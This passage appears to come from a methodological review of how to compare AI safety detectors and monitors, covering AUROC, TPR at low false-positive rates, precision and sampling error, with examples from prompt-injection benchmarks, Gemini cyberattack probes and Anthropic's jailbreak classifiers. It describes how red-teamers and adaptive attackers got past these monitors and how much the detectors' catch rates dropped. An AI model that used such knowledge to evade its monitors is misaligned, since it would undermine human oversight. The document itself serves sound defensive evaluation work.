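| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.4% | 32.0% |

Both versions caught between 85% and 90% of attacks on each benchmark, so it is roughly fair to compare their precision. Llama has the higher precision on AgentDrift and Claude on AgentDojo, and the 95% intervals don't overlap on either benchmark. Llama may have had an advantage on AgentDrift because a Llama 3.3 model generated the benchmark's traces. Claude's 32% precision on AgentDojo is an imprecise estimate, with an interval from 20% to 59%, because AgentDojo provided only 392 harmless traces.

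### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Prompt length can also change how detectors rank. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the internal activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The work informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini. Training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because their activations take up so much memory. The researchers therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

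They compare detectors by a weighted error. Their published results correspond to

error = (50 · F + 2 · H + 5 · M) / 57,

where F is the average FPR on ordinary harmless prompts, H the average FPR on hard negatives, and M the average share of attacks missed over five test sets. They chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on separate validation data. The weights reflect how rarely attacks occur and how reluctant the researchers were to flag ordinary prompts. By the usual formula for expected cost, weights of 50 and 5 mean that a miss is as bad as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary prompts if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack.

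The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads), and most of each prompt was computer code. The next table compares five probes.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
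| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

A probe that averages over all tokens tends to miss a harmful request in a long prompt, because thousands of harmless tokens lower the average. A probe that takes the highest score tends to flag harmless long prompts, because a longer prompt has more passages that could score highly by chance. The attention probe uses a weighted average, with weights learned from short prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes such averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

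The attention probe has a slightly lower error than the selected probe when the long prompts are left out of the formula, about 2.5% against 2.7%, but a clearly higher error when they are included. Both comparisons use the same measure and weights, so a developer who tested only short prompts could have chosen a probe that misses seven out of eight long attacks.

Even a measure that includes long prompts can hide this failure. Kramár and colleagues also report results with a weight of 1 instead of 5 for misses, after choosing new thresholds. The attention probe then ranks third among 15 detectors, although it misses 92% of long attacks. A detector that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each prompt drops from first place to eighth without making any more errors. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the new weight would make a miss count as much as about 200 false alarms instead of 1,000, so the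 two rankings suit operators who weigh misses and false alarms differently.

The kind of attack also matters. AlphaEvolve, an automated system that writes and improves programs, designed another probe with about the same weighted error as the selected one.

| Test set | Missed by the selected probe | Missed by the AlphaEvolve probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 11.3% |
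| Attacks from automated red-teaming | 42.5% | 27.6% |

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. If every attack resembled either the known jailbreaks or the attacks from automated red-teaming, the AlphaEvolve probe would miss fewer attacks once the red-teaming kind made up more than about 37% of the total. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times with different random starting values and reported the version that did best on the validation data, so retraining could change these figures.

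Updating the language model also changes a probe's inputs. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated updates by adding noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts inside a model. Small amounts of noise reduced a toxicity classifier's AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.50. They describe this noise as a rotation of about one degree, but their own formula for random noise gives about 30 degrees. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. Llorente-Saguer's probe, for example, lost much less AUROC when applied to the instruction-tuned version of its model. Both results concern how far a detector's performance falls, not whether an update changes which of two detectors ranks higher.

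### Flag rates on public chats and live traffic

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four generations of this system:

- The previous generation checked the user's prompt and the model's reply separately.
- The exchange classifier reads the reply together with the prompt.
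- The two-stage system has a small classifier that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one.
- The production system uses a linear probe for the screening, and combines the probe's score with a larger classifier's for the final decision.

Nobody can label every exchange in live traffic, so the researchers set the thresholds for the previous generation and the exchange classifier at the point where each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They set the threshold for the two-stage system's larger classifier in the same way.

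Detectors set to the same flag rate on public chats had different flag rates on live traffic. The previous generation flagged 0.073% of it and the exchange classifier 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, whereas in Tehabsim and colleagues' jailbreak study, detectors with thresholds set on curated instructions flagged up to 5.4 times the intended share of real prompts. An operator who wants to compare detectors when they disrupt users equally therefore needs to match their flag rates on the traffic they will handle.

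The production system flagged 0.05% of the traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long trial from December 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refuses, which is

flag rate = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR.

When harmful queries are rare, the FPR can't be much higher than the flag rate, which here is about 0.05%. That means at most about 500 false alarms per million queries. The flag rate doesn't determine the precision, though. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, 100 of the 500 flagged queries per million would be harmful, a precision of 20%. If one in 100,000 were harmful, the precision would be 2%.

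False alarms have practical consequences even at rates this low. The first published version of the classifiers refused 0.38% of live traffic and increased computing costs by almost a quarter. Cunningham and colleagues say this limited how widely the system could be used. Anthropic mentions that users get frustrated when the system refuses harmless questions. The two-stage design reduces this problem because the first stage can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone. In the production system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, roughly 110 times the share that the system finally refused.

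### Successful attacks per thousand queries

A flag rate measures only the burden a safeguard imposes. To measure the protection each system provides, Anthropic invited people to attack it and offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues count a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of eight forbidden questions, it gets an answer that an automated grader judges at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. They calculate the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries the attackers submitted.

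The counts are small, so chance could explain much of the difference between systems. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For a count of 13, the exact 95% interval for the expected number runs from 6.9 to 22.2. Dividing these limits by 695, the number of queries in thousands, gives an interval for the rate per thousand queries.

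| System | Live flag rate | Queries | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

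All four intervals overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is more informative. The previous generation and the two-stage system had 18 vulnerabilities between them, and the previous generation received 55% of their combined queries. If the two were equally secure, the chance that the previous generation would have 13 or more of the 18 is 11%. The corresponding chance is 25% for the comparison with the exchange classifier and 15% for the one with the production system.

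The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no more secure than the previous generation, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that the newer designs are better, although grouping them after seeing the results weakens it. The counts don't establish any order among the three. If the true rates of the two-stage and production systems matched the observed ones, a standard test would need roughly eight million queries to each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

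Even these calculations are optimistic, because they treat queries as independent trials when one person can submit thousands of related ones. The campaigns also differed in ways that could affect the rates. The previous generation guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before testing the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards, and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria. It found that these samples improved submissions, so the two-stage system may have faced better-prepared attackers than the exchange classifier did.

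The query count also depends partly on the classifier. To exclude people using the free access for other purposes, Cunningham and colleagues count only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A stricter classifier could push more users above 5%, which would raise the query count and lower the vulnerability rate even if the number of successful attacks stayed the same.

Other measures from the same campaigns produce different rankings. On average, participants found a high-risk vulnerability faster in the two-stage system than in the exchange classifier, which makes the exchange classifier look more secure. But one strategy against the exchange classifier produced sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, and no participant found a strategy that did this against the two-stage system.

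### Opponents who adapt

The earlier formulas assume that the shares of different events, eₖ, are the same for both detectors. But if attackers respond by moving to whatever the detector in use misses, detectors A and B face different populations, and no fixed test set can reproduce the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on some 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, and the best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. Such a test compares designs quickly, but the recorded attackers could not respond to the new probe.

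Abbasi and colleagues altered one property of the attacked traces that an attacker can influence, and left the detectors and their thresholds unchanged. LR-C's TPR dropped from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the GRU's from 68.2% to zero. The TPR of a detector based on the meaning of each step fell from 79.6% to 53.1%, so its lead over LR-C grew from 2.5 percentage points to about 50. They didn't check whether the altered attacks would still have succeeded against an agent.

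The result also depends on who attacks. Experts working outside Anthropic's reward programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find strategies that beat the two-stage system across the programme's forbidden questions. A company worried mainly about casual misuse could reasonably rely on the programme's results, but one worried about well-resourced groups would need to test its detectors against similarly equipped attackers.

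## Sampling error and the case for aggregate scores

The invented detectors in earlier sections had known TPRs and FPRs, but a developer has to estimate both from a test set. When events are rare, the estimates can be so poor that even the task measure misranks two detectors. An aggregate score uses every case, so it usually varies less between test sets. This is the best argument for comparing detectors by AUROC, even for an operator who needs a high TPR at a strict FPR.

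*Model Selection via the AUC* (Rosset, 2004) applies the argument to error rates. AUROC can be the better guide to which of two models will make fewer errors in future, even though it doesn't count errors. Choosing by the observed error rate risks an estimation error because the test set is finite. Using AUROC instead risks an approximation error, because the model with the higher true AUROC may not have the lower true error rate. AUROC is the safer choice when the approximation error is the smaller of the two.

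### How many cases each measure needs

A rate p estimated from n independent cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). *Statistical validation of a deep learning algorithm for dental anomaly detection* (2024) uses this formula to compute confidence intervals for the TPR and specificity (1 − FPR) of software that reads dental X-rays. When the FPR is small, its relative standard error is about 1/√k, where k is the number of false alarms. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 false alarms, which at an FPR of 0.1% takes about 100,000 harmless cases.

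Most of the safety test sets described so far have hundreds of harmless cases. One of the larger ones, which He and colleagues used for their probes, has about 11,000. At an FPR of 1%, a detector would raise about 110 false alarms on that set, and the standard error would be about 10% of the FPR. At 0.1%, it would raise about 11, and the standard error would be about 30% of the FPR, so the lower end of their logarithmic area depends on a handful of conversations.

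A detector may raise no false alarms only because it was tested on too few harmless cases. If its true FPR is p, the chance of no false alarms in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Three thousand harmless cases without a false alarm therefore show only that the FPR is probably below 0.1%. The word-based detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested on AgentDrift flagged none of 825 harmless traces, so its FPR is probably below about 0.4%. Its precision at a 2% attack rate, estimated at 100%, could therefore be as low as 77%.

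The number of events limits how precisely the TPR can be estimated. With 50 events, a TPR of 44% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 58%. This simple interval is unreliable near 0 and 1. For a detector that finds one of 50 events, the interval runs from −2% to 6%. *ssROC* (2023), which deals with test sets that have few labelled cases, recommends computing the interval for the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), and converting the limits back. Here that gives an interval of 0.3% to 13%.

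*Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) points out that at a fixed threshold the errors in the TPR and FPR are independent, because the TPR is estimated only from events and the FPR only from harmless cases. Two 97.5% intervals therefore form a rectangle that contains the true operating point about 95% of the time. But a developer who wants the TPR at a given FPR usually has to choose the threshold using the same harmless cases, which adds another error. If the developer chooses the lowest threshold that gives only one false alarm in 1,000 harmless cases, the measured FPR is 0.1%, but the 95% range for the true FPR is 0.02% to 0.56%.

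AUROC is much less sensitive to the number of harmless cases. Its standard error is approximately

√(σ²_event / n_event + σ²_harmless / n_harmless),

where σ_event is the standard deviation, across events, of the share of harmless cases that each event outscores, and σ_harmless is the standard deviation, across harmless cases, of the share of events that outscore each one. For detector A from the earlier sections, which has the higher AUROC, both are 0.13. For detector B, which has the higher TPR at low FPRs, they are 0.22 and 0.09. The table gives the resulting standard errors.

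| Events | Harmless cases | TPR at FPR 0.1%, A | TPR at FPR 0.1%, B | AUROC, A | AUROC, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 8 points | 9 points | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 5 points | 7 points | 0.018 | 0.031 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 2 points | 2 points | 0.006 | 0.010 |

The AUROC and TPR scales aren't comparable, although the AUROC columns look much better. The true AUROCs of A and B differ by less than 0.03, while their true TPRs differ by 30 percentage points. The reliability of a ranking depends on the size of the gap relative to its standard error.

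### How often each measure identifies the better detector

Suppose the better detector is the one with the higher TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. Between A and B, whose curves cross, that is B. Detector E is a slightly improved version of A, and its curve doesn't cross A's. Its event scores have a mean of 2.3 instead of 2 and the same standard deviation of 1. E has an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.921 for A, and a TPR of 21% at that FPR, compared with 14%. The gap in AUROC is almost the same as the one between A and B, but here the detector with the higher AUROC is the better one.

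The next table shows how often a developer would identify the better detector using each measure. The figures are based on normal approximations and the assumption that the two detectors' scores are independent within each class.

| Events | Harmless cases | B over A, by AUROC | B over A, by TPR | E over A, by AUROC | E over A, by TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 23% | 99% | 87% | 74% |
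| 50 | 100,000 | 23% | over 99% | 87% | 84% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 8% | over 99% | 98% | 78% |
| 200 | 100,000 | 7% | over 99% | 99% | 97% |

When the detectors' ROC curves don't cross, AUROC is a better guide than TPR on every test set. With 50 events and 1,000 harmless cases, a developer using TPR would choose the wrong detector about twice as often as one using AUROC. Adding events doesn't help the developer using TPR much, because the threshold still depends on one or two of the highest-scoring harmless cases.

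Adding harmless cases removes most of AUROC's advantage, and a sample of live traffic contains plenty of them. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, 50 events come with about 500,000 harmless cases. The argument from sampling error is therefore strongest for small, curated test sets, where both classes number in the hundreds.

When the curves cross, noise is hardly a problem for the TPR. B catches three times as many events as A, so even a rough estimate shows the difference. AUROC ranks B above A in 23% of test sets with 50 events, and only because sampling error sometimes outweighs A's higher true AUROC.

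### A simulation with rare self-harm events

Some researchers have worried that rarity itself makes AUROC unreliable. Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) tested this with health records in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*. They started from about three million mental health visits, one per patient, with 149 predictors such as diagnoses and medications. The event was fatal or nonfatal self-harm within 90 days, which followed 0.92% of visits.

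They fitted models to these records and used them to generate new outcomes at half, equal to and twice the original event rate. They then drew training sets of 5,000 to 1,000,000 visits and trained three kinds of model on them: logistic regression, ridge regression (a version that keeps the coefficients small) and random forests. They did 2,500 runs for each combination of event rate, training set size and model. In each run they estimated AUROC by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on nine tenths of the data and tests it on the rest. As the true value, they took the average performance on separate sets of 1.6 million visits.

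The number of events determined how well the estimates matched the true AUROC, and the event rate made no separate difference. Small training sets with few events gave biased estimates, but by about 1,837 events the bias was practically zero at every event rate. Confidence intervals calculated from a standard formula also reached their intended coverage by that number of events. Estimates of the TPR also depended on the number of events, while estimates of the FPR depended on the number of harmless cases. Precision, accuracy and F1 depended partly on the event rate as well.

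The figure of 1,837 events is not a minimum for testing a finished detector. It is one point on the simulation's grid of sizes and rates, where the next smaller number of events is about 920. The same events also had to train the models, and much of the worst bias came from logistic regressions with about as many predictors as events. Minus and colleagues conclude that AUROC is reliable for rare events if there are enough of them. They mean that the estimate is close to the true AUROC, which does not show that the true AUROC ranks the models correctly.

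Their own results include two cases in which it doesn't. The table gives the true values at the threshold that flagged the 5% of training visits with the highest predicted risk.

| Training visits | Event rate | Model | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.46% | Random forest | 0.813 | 35.3% | 4.9% |
| 50,000 | 0.46% | Logistic regression | 0.809 | 45.4% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.84% | Random forest | 0.800 | 31.9% | 4.5% |
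| 10,000 | 1.84% | Logistic regression | 0.745 | 35.0% | 4.4% |

In both cases the random forest has the higher AUROC, but logistic regression finds more of the patients at risk with slightly fewer false alarms. Sampling error can't explain this, because each figure is an average over 2,500 runs with thousands of events in each evaluation set. In the first case, a clinic that could follow up only 5% of its patients would lose ten percentage points of TPR by choosing the random forest for its higher AUROC.

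Minus and colleagues don't recommend that choice. They say the intended use should determine the measure, and they give the example of the true positive rate among the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk.

### Why stability doesn't prevent misranking

When the worse detector has the higher true AUROC, more data makes a developer who relies on AUROC more likely to choose it. Such a developer chooses A, the worse detector, over B 77% of the time with 50 events and 99% of the time with 500. A significance test does not prevent this, because with about 730 events it would have an 80% chance of finding A's AUROC significantly higher than B's at the 5% level. If harmless cases were plentiful, a test of TPR would need only about 31 events to have the same chance of finding B's significantly higher than A's.

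The same distinction applies to *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024), which compares 18 measures in 156 data scenarios. It varies the prevalence while keeping the sample size and the relationships between the variables constant, and checks how much each measure's ranking of five machine-learning models and a random guesser changes. AUROC's rankings changed least. This consistency is useful to someone who wants results from one test set to hold on another with a different prevalence. But AUROC would also put A above B at every prevalence, including for operators who should choose B.

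### The cost of choosing by a different measure

Škvára and colleagues measured how much a user loses by selecting a detector with one measure when another matters. They ran four common anomaly detectors with various settings on benchmark datasets built from 36 public ones. For each pair of measures, they selected the detector and settings that scored best on the first and calculated how far that choice fell short of the best possible value of the second, as a percentage of that value. The table shows the average loss in TPR at an FPR of 1%, first with clean training data and then with training data containing 5% anomalies.

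| Measure used for selection | Loss, clean data | Loss, 5% anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| Area on a logarithmic FPR axis | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Area up to an FPR of 5% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Area up to an FPR of 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| TPR at an FPR of 5% | 4.5% | 4.6% |

On clean data, choosing a detector by AUROC sacrifices little performance on average, and AUROC is a better guide than the TPR at the wrong FPR. AUROC and the TPR at 1% FPR also rank the four types of detector in the same order on average. This is good evidence for using aggregate scores when the false-alarm limit is uncertain. A developer who chooses a detector by its TPR at 5% FPR and then has to meet a 1% limit may do worse than one who chooses by AUROC.

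However, the average loss can be low even when some individual losses are large. Across detectors and settings, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between AUROC and the TPR at 1% averaged 0.65. Ties aside, the two measures ranked roughly one pair in six in opposite orders.

The experiment also understates the drawback of noisy measures. Škvára and colleagues selected the detectors and calculated the losses on the same test data, to isolate the mismatch between measures from other sources of error. If one detector had the highest TPR at 1% by luck, that value counted as the best possible one, and selection by AUROC was penalized if it chose a different detector. If they had calculated the losses on fresh data, the measures restricted to low FPRs would probably have had a smaller lead.

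### Areas restricted to low false-positive rates

Averaging over a range of low FPRs reduces noise without bringing in thresholds that nobody would use. Škvára and colleagues expected the logarithmic area to be the most versatile measure, but the area up to an FPR of 5% did slightly better. They think noise was responsible, because the logarithmic area gives a large weight to the lowest FPRs, where a few harmless cases determine the curve. In work by He and colleagues, a logarithmic area that leaves out FPRs below 0.1% closely followed the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

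The invented detectors show how well the compromise can work. With 50 events and 1,000 harmless cases, a developer who used the area up to an FPR of 1% would choose B over A more than 99% of the time and E over A about 83% of the time. With AUROC, the developer would do slightly better at choosing E (87%) but far worse at choosing B (23%). With 100,000 harmless cases, a developer using the restricted area would choose E about 90% of the time, which is better than with either AUROC or the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

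### Paired comparisons

Testing both detectors on the same cases reduces the sampling error in the difference between their scores. If some events are hard for both, a sample with unusually many of them lowers both scores and leaves the gap much the same. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many participants a study needs to tell an AUROC of 0.80 from one of 0.82. For an 80% chance of a significant result, it needs between 909 and 3,709 people with the disease and as many without it. Detecting a gap of 0.10 requires only 36 to 142 in each group. For continuous scores, raising the correlation between the two tests from 0.3 to 0.8 cuts the required number by 68%.

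*pROC*, a software package for ROC analysis, uses the bootstrap to account for this correlation. It draws cases at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is the same size. By default it draws events and harmless cases separately, so their numbers stay fixed. It calculates both detectors' AUROCs on the same resample, records the difference and repeats the process 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the recorded differences estimates the standard error of the observed difference. The same procedure works for an area restricted to low FPRs.

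A paired test can reveal a difference between two detectors even when their separate confidence intervals overlap. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests on AgentDrift, the 95% intervals for the AUROCs of the monitor (0.837 to 0.874) and LR-C (0.862 to 0.895) overlap, but the paired interval for the monitor's deficit is 0.002 to 0.043, which excludes zero.

The bootstrap resamples only the harmless cases already in the test set, so if the threshold depends on the two highest-scoring ones, every resample draws on the same few extreme scores. Minus and colleagues also warn that the standard bootstrap may work poorly for measures close to 0 or 1. Related cases are another problem, because 100 versions of one attack contain less information than 100 different attacks. For AgentDojo, Abbasi and colleagues therefore resampled 117 groups of traces, each from a single user task, rather than individual traces.

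### Discarded events and synthetic events

Developers sometimes discard events to give a test set a realistic prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues had 825 harmless traces and 831 attacks, so to reach a 2% attack rate they would have had to discard all but 17 of the attacks. An earlier version of their study did subsample the attacks, and its interval for LR-C's AUPRC at 2% was 2.46 times as wide as the one they got by keeping every attack and weighting the harmless traces more heavily. Narrowing an interval that much usually takes about six times as much data.

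Reweighting is therefore better than discarding events, but it doesn't add harmless cases. At a 2% attack rate, each false alarm in that test set counts 49 times. Three false alarms then count as 147 but still provide only three observations.

Synthetic events can enlarge the rare class. For example, a language model can write thousands of attacks, which shrinks the standard error. But the standard error measures only how much results would vary between samples from the same generator, not how much generated attacks differ from real ones. With 50 real events and plenty of harmless cases, the gap between the TPRs of A and B has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If synthetic events shift the apparent gap by more than that, even an unlimited number of them would give a worse estimate of the true gap than the 50 real ones.

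Shifts between benchmarks can be large. In AgentDrift's synthetic data, attacked traces tended to contain shorter tool outputs than harmless ones. In AgentDojo's recorded runs, the outputs in attacked traces were slightly longer on average. A detector that relies on length would therefore score higher on AgentDrift because of a pattern that doesn't hold in AgentDojo.

Recorded runs can have the same weakness if somebody wrote the attacks from a template. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless traces. Abbasi and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.998 for a rule that only looks for these phrases. Synthetic events are most useful for finding kinds of attack that a detector misses, and less useful for ranking two detectors with close scores.

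### When an aggregate score is the better guide

AUROC is a good choice when one detector's curve dominates the other's, because both measures then have the same true order and AUROC usually estimates it with less noise. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* applies this idea to curves that are completely described by a single number, the diagnostic odds ratio. For such curves, the full area and any area restricted to low FPRs rank detectors identically. The paper suggests testing whether the two observed curves depart from this model. If the test finds no departure, one compares the full areas to gain statistical power. If it does, one compares the restricted areas.

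The first test is the weak point because, with 50 events, it could easily miss a real difference in shape. The developer would then use AUROC just when the data are too poor to show that the curves cross. Equal AUROCs are no evidence that the curves are similar. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* mentions two ways of reading electrocardiograms that both had an AUROC of 0.74, although one may be better at low FPRs and the other at high ones. It is safer to have an independent reason to expect dominance, such as that the two detectors share a design and one had more training data.

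An aggregate score also makes sense when nobody has settled the threshold yet. A research group that publishes a general-purpose detector can't know what false positive rate (FPR) each user will tolerate, and the results of Škvára and colleagues show that guessing can lead to a poor choice of detector. But if every plausible user needs an FPR below 5%, the area under the curve up to 5% covers the range they all need and leaves out the rest.

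The third case is a test set too small to measure performance at the operating point. With 200 harmless cases and an FPR limit of 0.1%, the expected number of false alarms is 0.2. That gives almost no information about where to set the threshold, so the TPR at that limit is little more than a guess. A developer can instead compare areas under the ROC curve up to the lowest FPR that still produces about ten false alarms, which is 5% for 200 harmless cases and 1% for 1,000. This comparison assumes that the detectors rank in the same order at 0.1%.

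How much risk to accept depends on how likely the curves are to cross. In the example with 50 events and 1,000 harmless cases, using the TPR instead of AUROC lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points in choosing between A and E but raises it by 76 in choosing between A and B. If all comparisons were of these two kinds, AUROC would be a better guide than the TPR only when fewer than about one in seven involved curves that cross like those of A and B. To be a better guide than the area up to an FPR of 1%, it would need fewer than one in twenty. AUROC would do better in these comparisons if the crossings were less dramatic, because B's advantage at low FPRs is unusually easy to see.
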